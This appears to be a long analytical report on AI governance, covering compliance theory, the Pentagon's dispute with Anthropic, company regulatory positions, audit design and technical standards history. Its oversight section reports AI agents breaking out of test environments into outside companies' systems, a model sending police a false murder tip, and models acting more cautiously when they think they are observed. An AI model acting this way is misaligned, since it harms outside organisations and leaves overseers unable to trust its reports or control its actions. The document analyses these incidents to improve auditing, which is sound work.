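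Whether a strict European rule on AI spreads abroad probably depends on the kind of oversight it requires. Rules on individual decisions are easy to confine to Europe, because a college can have a clerk approve every rejection of a German applicant and let software handle other rejections alone. But a developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice, so a European duty to test it during training would in practice also cover the model that Americans use. The section on manipulation in OpenAI's governance framework may be an early sign of European influence. However, a developer can delay releasing a model in Europe or never release it there, and models it uses only in-house may stay outside European law.

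A market-access condition also changes the payoffs in the dilemma. If the lone lax developer loses European sales worth 1.5, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by being strict. Moving its engineers to another country would not help, because the condition applies to a product wherever it comes from. But the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, and a company has little reason to adopt a European rule worldwide before it applies in Europe.

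### Are penalties necessary?

Parties often keep promises even when they might gain by breaking them. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but they argue that reassessing whether each commitment is still worthwhile takes up officials' time, that states negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and that governments feel bound by law.

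Chayes and Chayes think states' failures to comply with treaties are seldom deliberate. More often the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the social and economic changes it requires take time. During the Cold War, Washington accused Moscow every year of breaking arms treaties, but Chayes and Chayes consider all the alleged violations open to dispute except one, a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. If they are right, clearer rules, technical help and openness should achieve more than punishment.

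Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance with little enforcement may mean only that they avoid treaties that would be hard to keep. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts no more mistakes at its concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces.

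Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by raising tariffs again. The punishment has to last two periods to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets deeper. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose.

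The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues offer is mixed but mostly supports their theory. As world trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. The ambitious naval treaty of the 1920s had serious compliance problems, and the Japanese, in a historian's words, broke it "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". However, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep arms cuts around 1990 without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have required less change than they seemed to. That may be true, but their theory is hard to refute if they can reclassify counterexamples as agreements that required little change.

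Each account is useful for different AI rules. A hospital whose overworked staff miss a system's errors has a capacity problem, and training would probably help more than a fine. South Korea's first year without fines and the EU AI Office's preference for dialogue suit that kind of problem.

The frontier developers' record looks more like what Downs and colleagues would predict. Most signatories kept the easy part of the Seoul commitments by publishing a safety framework, but several have weakened their promises to stop. Keeping those promises could have meant losing their lead. Downs and colleagues also argue that a penalty must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it, even if that looks unfair. By that test, South Korea's maximum fine is too small to deter a large developer.

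### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Sometimes a customer, rather than a rival, makes it expensive for a developer to keep strict rules. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The limit on autonomous warfare is a human oversight rule because it keeps people involved in decisions to kill.

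In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept one on autonomous killing, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, and one on surveillance, arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do there.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, the department would label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department applied the label.

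Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows the position of the only strict party in the dilemma. If every vendor had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had no laxer supplier to turn to, though it could still have tried to compel a vendor.

The limits would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. They existed only in a contract, and the District Court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used its model. Without a leak, q would have been close to zero.

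The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

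Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. That worry is reasonable, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, but it is about who sets the limits. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, they would bind every vendor and the Pentagon, and no company would lose a contract by insisting on them.

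### The antitrust suit

Developers could also agree among themselves to be strict, but competition law makes that risky. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

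The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because rivals can separately endorse the same essay without making a deal. Still, courts have good reason to be suspicious of such cooperation. The strict agreement between Alder and Birch works like a price-fixing cartel. Each member gives up a quick profit because it expects the others to notice cheating and retaliate. Unlike a cartel, a safety agreement may benefit the public when it holds, but slower competition can also mean worse products and less pressure to lower prices.

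Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Even if the suit eventually fails, it makes Altman's position look riskier, because lawyers may advise companies against the talks in which rivals could compare safeguards or arrange to check on each other.

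The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Fortune quotes their lead lawyer as objecting to safety that depends on "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. That argument supports a public rule, but by the time the plaintiffs sued, Trump had rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

### What the companies ask of regulators

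Most large developers say they want some public rule, but they disagree about which one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of these developers, including Microsoft's from 2023.

| Company | Government's role before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
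| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would become the main testing body; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits that would at first focus on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A regulator would license powerful models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
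| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models and lend staff during training | None mentioned |

These positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, so it would gain from a rule that made its rivals pause too. Google's plan would let the developer make the first judgement. Licences would probably burden a start-up more than Microsoft, and United Nations University warns more generally that complex rules favour companies that can afford large legal teams. Regulators should expect each company to favour a rule it could easily follow, though a proposal that serves its author can still be good policy.

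The disagreement also illustrates Fearon's point about bargaining. Anthropic and Google might both prefer either company's plan to no national rule, yet each has a reason to hold out for its own. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws with a federal law weaker than its own proposal. OpenAI would let state laws lead towards a national standard.

Meta rejects any review before release. It argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could end the United States' lead. If one month could decide the race, d would be very low and even excellent monitoring might not sustain a strict agreement. But the argument assumes that only American companies would have to wait. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Meta calls for cooperation between the leading developers and the US government but does not address whether countries should cooperate.

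### The United States and China

A rule that bound both countries would remove much of Meta's objection, but no court or regulator has authority over both governments. Each would have to detect cheating and respond to it on its own. If leaders on either side believe that the first country to build a superhuman system will dominate the other permanently, they have little reason to value future cooperation.

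The United States and China would also struggle to find terms that both consider fair. In Fearon's model, equally powerful states find balanced deals easiest to enforce, because the side that gets less from an unbalanced deal has more reason to break it. A freeze on AI capabilities at today's levels would preserve the American lead, so China would be tempted to cheat. A common ceiling that let China catch up would end that lead, so the United States would probably resist it.

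Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The treaty would be modeled on the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). But Downs and colleagues point out that the second SALT agreement would have let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as much as each had already planned. An AI treaty could similarly set limits that neither country expected to reach.

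Even so, a shallow treaty might be worth having. Chayes and Chayes argue that a loose agreement can be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Washington and Beijing could start where cheating would gain them little. Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is a plausible candidate, at least as it applies to the public, because neither government gains an advantage by letting its companies' chatbots teach strangers to make a pathogen.

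## Can an outsider check whether human oversight works?

The strict agreement between Alder and Birch lasts only if each has a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. When a rule requires a person to supervise an AI system, an inspector can easily confirm that the person exists and has a stop button, but finding out whether that person would notice a harmful action in time is much harder. In experiments, people often fail to notice in time. In 2026, Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside computer systems.

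### Supervisors who miss errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thought the policies could even make matters worse, because a human supervisor gives agencies a false sense of security about a faulty algorithm and helps them and their suppliers escape blame. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so.

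Supervisors can also add errors. In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases from case files, with and without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions under some conditions.

A more recent study looks at people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, an error made its code fail the automatic checks. In the last two, the code passed the checks but contained a "silent" error, such as a mishandled unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples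 and question the agent.

They failed to fix the silent error in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61 percent. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily spotted the errors that made the checks fail, so the difficulty was noticing a problem without a warning.

Skill helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57 percent of the silent errors and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing a visible failure may also have helped, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to establish how fast vigilance fades, but they suggest that one success may be enough to make people relax.

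The experiment also shows why activity logs are weak evidence of supervision. Participants who fixed a silent error did not type faster or move the cursor more than those who missed it. They spent a larger share of the task not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), possibly because they were reading and thinking. Neither eye tracking nor heart and breathing data gave a reliable sign of good supervision. Time on task was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed an error and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

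A professional who has to answer for the result might do better than these participants, who were 19 to 35 years old and had little at stake. But a third of the participants' tasks contained a silent error, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than many professionals have, who may see only one error a month.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a more realistic job, in which a person and several AI agents ran three X-ray experiments together. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors made by one group of agents, and the agents caught many of the others. The person also noticed some things that the agents had missed, including that the measurements were on a grid five times coarser than the settings allowed. Human supervision was useful, but it would have been a poor safeguard on its own. The true detection rates may be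 lower, because the researchers could not count errors that nobody found.

### One real alert in 63

Even a much better supervisor would struggle when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. Its overseer flags 80 percent of the harmful actions and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones:

- True alerts: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- False alerts: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

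Only about one alert in 63 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the overseer needs 42 hours a week, and two harmful actions still get through. After dozens of false alarms in a row, many people would start dismissing alerts without looking properly, so the share of harmful actions caught would fall below 80 percent.

Catching every harmful action would add only two true alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent would help the overseer far more, because only about 50 false alerts would remain and one alert in seven would be real. An auditor who asks only what share of harmful actions an overseer catches would therefore miss the effect of false alarms.

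### What went unnoticed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models began accessing the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later said that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, whose owners it would notify.

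OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff let the test continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the company shut down the compromised service and paused its cybersecurity tests, but it resumed them on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not grasp why the message board mattered. People had seen the warning signs and had the power to stop the test, so a rule requiring only monitoring and a stop button would not have prevented the break-in.

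OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models had broken into outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic identified all three by 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The first two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

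In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. The AI agent that ran the first search had missed a set of records from tests with internet access.

A smaller incident also took a long time to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen websites when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam, so no detective acted on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and other cases, some on federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each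 agency and briefed the White House.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time before the developer noticed | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaks into outside systems, January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months | The affected parties |
| Three more break-ins by Anthropic models, from April | Anthropic, by 24 July | About three months for the earliest | The affected organisations, from 27 July |
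| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 11 days | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip, 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days | The police on 7 October, and the White House |

No regulator found any of these incidents, but an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a different one. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. Because the institute ran the tests itself, it had the records and did not depend on the developer to search them.

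Shorter reporting deadlines would have done little to reduce most of these delays. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens, so a company that never searches its records might never have anything to report. Anthropic's delays are public partly because it searched and published the results. A regulator that punished every late discovery could discourage companies from searching.

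Companies can also misunderstand an incident after they find it. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. One of the company's new automated monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, though other monitors would have caught it. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its own AI agents.

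### How many cases an auditor must read

An outside auditor usually has to rely on a sample. If failures occur once in 1,000 cases, independently of one another, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no failure is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 cases. For other rare failures, a good approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

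This assumes that the auditor recognises every failure they read. An auditor who recognised only 39 percent, the rate at which participants in the coding experiment fixed silent errors, would need about 7,600 cases. A clean sample would not prove that the system was safe. An agent that takes a million actions a day and fails once in 2,000 would have about a one-in-five chance of passing a 3,000-case audit, even though it fails 500 times a day.

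Serious failures can be much rarer than one in 1,000. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, an auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total. Reading them would have been slow, because each run with a break-in contained 10 to 34 hours of work by the model. No sample could have found the January break-in, because its records were not among the 141,006 runs.

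A targeted search is more efficient. After the fourth discovery, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. A person who spent one minute on each flagged record would have needed about 77 working years, so auditors will have to let AI do most of the reading. They would also need to check the AI reviewer, particularly if the company under audit made it.

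Auditors can create rare failures instead of waiting for them. At the German college in the earlier example, an auditor could submit 50 fictitious applications with foreign certificates that the translation tool misreads, then count how many of the wrongful rejections the clerk stops. If the clerk stopped 40, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the clerk catches between about 67 and 89 percent of errors of this kind. The auditor could learn more about the clerk from these 50 cases than from thousands of ordinary ones, provided that the clerk could not tell which were fake.

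But auditors can plant only the errors they think of. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real, and that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope.

Models may also behave differently during an audit. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that models adapt their answers to whom they believe they are talking to. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The average effect was small, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. Similarly, when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the break-in, the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see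 its answers.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Krywko, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no cue that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that auditors cannot anticipate new problems by sampling at random. Records of ordinary use and planted cases complement each other, since the records show what a model already does and the planted cases test how staff would respond to something worse.

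### What a credible audit needs

An auditor needs access, a criterion to judge against, independence, competence and freedom to publish. Current plans meet some of these requirements much better than others. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December. A third arrangement, METR's investigation of the four break-ins at Anthropic, covers only those incidents.

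Auditors need access to people as well as documents. Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none. That is an exaggeration, but documents alone would probably not explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue. METR's agreement with Anthropic is strong on this point because it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The investigation lasts eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic could therefore in principle refuse more time, though it says it intends to give METR as long as METR needs.

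The lack of an agreed standard is a bigger problem. Krywko reports that there is none for a rigorous AI audit, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set one. An auditor could confirm that a company has monitors, trained staff and a stop button without learning whether they work together. A more useful standard might require staff to detect and stop nine out of ten planted sabotage attempts within an hour, with a limit on false alarms. Nuclear inspectors already work towards explicit detection goals. METR can investigate the break-ins without such a standard because its job is to explain what happened, but it cannot certify from that investigation that Anthropic's oversight works in general.

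Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and her firm could benefit from the minimum qualifications and accreditation that she recommends. Her description of the gap is still convincing, because an auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

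Amodei's plan creates a different risk. Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office with staff and drink with them on Friday nights may find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet auditors would struggle to get the access to staff that Chiodo wants without spending time with them. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk, as would letting someone other than the company choose them. Anthropic itself has proposed assigning assessors at random.

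Competence may be the hardest requirement to meet quickly. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to test a company's controls, but neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. An expert on AI models may know little about why a tired analyst ignores repeated alerts, so audits of human oversight probably also need people who study attention and error, whom neither Chiodo nor Desai mentions.

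Finally, auditors need to be able to publish what they find. Amodei's plan would let evaluators do this, but Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact means "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". He goes too far, because publishing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers.

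The exception for proprietary information is harder to defend. A company could plausibly apply it to the number of alerts its staff ignored, which an outsider would need to know. When METR earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, which was a partial remedy. It would be safer to let someone outside the company decide whether a redaction was justified.

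## Why did some international technical standards spread without enforcement?

Companies follow many technical standards that no regulator enforces. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, cites a count of more than 250 standards in the design of a single laptop. Many of these let the laptop work with other devices and networks, so a manufacturer that ignored them would struggle to sell its laptops. Standards bodies are now writing standards for how companies manage and supervise AI, but companies have much less reason to follow those voluntarily.

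### From the telegraph to the web

In the early 1860s, telegrams often stopped at European borders so that clerks could translate them into the next country's system. Representatives of twenty European states met in Paris in 1865 to agree on common standards, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) recounts in *Connecting the world and beyond*. They founded the ITU, then called the International Telegraph Union.

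Governments negotiated the telegraph rules, but engineers set up most of the later standards bodies. *Engineering Rules* (2019), by JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, traces the history of these bodies, which MIT News summarises as three waves. In the first, engineers standardised industrial parts such as screw threads, so that a workshop could replace a lost screw with one from any supplier. The American thread spread with the help of two very large customers, the US Navy and the Pennsylvania Railroad. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, dates from 1906.

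The second wave followed the Second World War and helped create a global market, most visibly through the standard shipping container. Delegates from 25 countries met in London in 1946 to found the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which formally began in February 1947. *The International Organization for Standardization* (Bijlmakers, 2023) says that ISO at first only reconciled existing national standards and called the results "Recommendations". It later began writing its own standards, and since 1971 has called them "International Standards".

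The third wave concerned computing. The Internet Engineering Task Force, founded in 1986, writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data. Anyone can take part as an individual, and its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. Tim Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium in 1994 to do similar work for the web.

Yates and Murphy think that many of these engineers were serving the public good, and that some even expected standards to bring world peace. Büthe, in *Engineers as Visionaries?*, finds their history valuable but too rosy. Engineers he knows describe young colleagues who join a committee expecting to look for the best technical answer, then leave in frustration when they meet commercial interests and coalition building. Both accounts can be true, since idealists may have been necessary to found the committees while companies had their own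 reasons to use the standards.

### Connection standards and safety standards

A company usually adopts a connection standard because, once others use it, leaving gains nothing. California and the EU would keep a shared incident form for the same reason. Cheating is also pointless, because a plug that does not fit is useless to its buyer. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a great fire in Baltimore in the early 1900s. Fire crews came from as far away as New York but mostly had to stand and watch, because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

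Even a useful connection standard can fail if people have already invested in something else. Büthe and Mattli point out that countries still use different electrical plugs, although a common one would help trade and some current designs are less safe than they could be. Switching would take hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, new sockets in every building.

Safety standards differ because companies can profit by ignoring them. A manufacturer that uses thinner steel in a boiler saves money on every sale, and the buyer may not notice until the boiler explodes. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed a boiler law two years later, and other states gradually wrote the engineers' own boiler code into law. Ship safety rules also depend on inspectors to enforce them.

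Liability can sometimes give businesses a reason to check that products meet a standard, even without an inspector. Büthe and Mattli give the example of a gas stove that lacks a common safety feature. The shop that sells it and the technician who installs it could both be liable for an accident, so they have reason to check, even if the customer never looks at the label. This works when a standard is easy to check at the point of sale and the harm is easy to trace. Neither is usually true of human oversight. A college buying an AI admissions agent can check that it has a stop button, but it can't tell how often a clerk will use the button correctly.

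AI companies have behaved much as this distinction would predict. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. No regulator had asked them to, but the shared protocol let each company use tools that developers had built for the others. All three companies have weakened their promises to pause development.

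### How ISO and the IEC write a standard

Each country has one member body in ISO and one in the IEC. A country that wants to work on a subject becomes a participating member of the relevant committee. Under the current rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The committee votes on a proposal for a new standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts.
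2. Those experts write a working draft.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the experts revise it until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. All the national bodies vote, over 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies normally vote on a final draft for six weeks, with the same thresholds.

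Suppose 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour, which is 70 percent. Another 20 countries, which did not work on the draft, vote 16 to 4 in favour. The draft fails because 13 of the 50 votes, or 26 percent, are against. If one opposing country had voted in favour, the share against would have been 24 percent and the draft would have passed.

A standard that fails its first vote can still be approved. Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, failed its first ISO/IEC vote in September 2007. After a meeting to address the objections, countries had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reports that 75 percent of participating members then voted in favour, and 14 percent of all voting countries voted against.

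Consensus can exist without unanimous agreement, as long as no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The chair can move on after trying in good faith to resolve an objection. When countries vote, a "no" without technical comments does not count. A government that thinks a standard gives workers too little protection would therefore have to turn its complaint into a technical one.

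Most of the experts who write standards work for companies, which usually pay for their time and travel. Committees therefore have members who know the products, but the firms that will have to follow a standard also pay most of the people who write it. Engineers told Büthe that consumer and civil society groups are mostly absent, so the people a standard is meant to protect may learn of its flaws only after publication.

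### Who wins in a standards committee

Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in 2001 and 2002 to learn why some firms get their way in these committees. They received 1,385 replies from five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. About 93 percent of the European firms thought standards should be international first and foremost, compared with 52 percent of the American firms.

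The researchers attribute this to European firms hearing about new standards earlier. Most European countries have a single national standards body, which passes on news from Geneva and settles on one national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which sell their standards and reserve information for paying members. By the last stage at which a firm could still influence a standard, 83 percent of European firms typically knew about it, but fewer than 70 percent of American firms did. Early involvement matters because committees do not normally reopen settled questions.

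Political power mattered less than one might expect. American firms rarely asked Congress or the Commerce Department for help, and with other factors controlled for, larger firms were no more likely to take part than smaller ones. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) reports that in accounting standards, by contrast, American interests tend to prevail because American financial institutions are better organised for the task.

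The survey relied on firms' own reports and is now 25 years old. It did not include China, which has since greatly increased its participation and leadership in both ISO and the IEC, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*. Still, the main finding probably applies to AI, so a government or charity that waits for the public consultation on an oversight standard will find that others have already decided most of it.

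### How trade law gave voluntary standards force

Governments can use standards to keep out foreign goods. In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety body, at the request of Japanese ski makers, adopted a design standard that no foreign ski met. The official reason was that Japanese snow was different. The United States and European governments began a trade complaint, and Japan withdrew the standard, but by then the season's sales were nearly over.

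Since the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995, its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has required governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A parallel agreement covers food safety. Companies can still ignore an ISO standard, but a government that departs from one risks a legal challenge.

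The dispute over beef hormones tested how much force this gave to standards. The European Community, as the EU was then called in trade matters, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. In July 1995 the UN's food standards commission, Codex Alimentarius, approved standards that treated five of them as safe if farmers used them properly. The vote was 33 to 29, far from a consensus. The United States and Canada challenged the European ban.

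The United States and Canada won their WTO challenge to Europe's ban on hormone-treated meat. According to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may choose a high level of protection, but found that the ban did not rationally follow from Europe's own risk assessments. Europe missed the 13 May 1999 deadline to comply. The WTO then let the United States impose 100 percent duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, the WTO's estimate of the exports American farmers were losing. ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* reports that Canada could retaliate against a further C$11.3 million of trade.

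Europe revised the ban in 2003, citing new risk assessments, and argued that it now complied, but the United States kept its duties. In 2008 the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the revised ban was lawful, because it could not complete the analysis. In a 2009 deal, Europe admitted more hormone-free beef duty-free and the United States reduced its retaliation. In December 2016 Washington took steps to bring the duties back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017). A 2019 deal reserved up to 35,000 tonnes a year of Europe's existing quota for American beef, but hormone-treated beef remained banned.

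The WTO had therefore penalized the ban without ending it. The penalty was fairly small, and it fell on exporters of unrelated goods such as Roquefort cheese. Downs and colleagues argued that a penalty must be at least as large as the violator's gain, but the WTO based this one on the American beef industry's losses.

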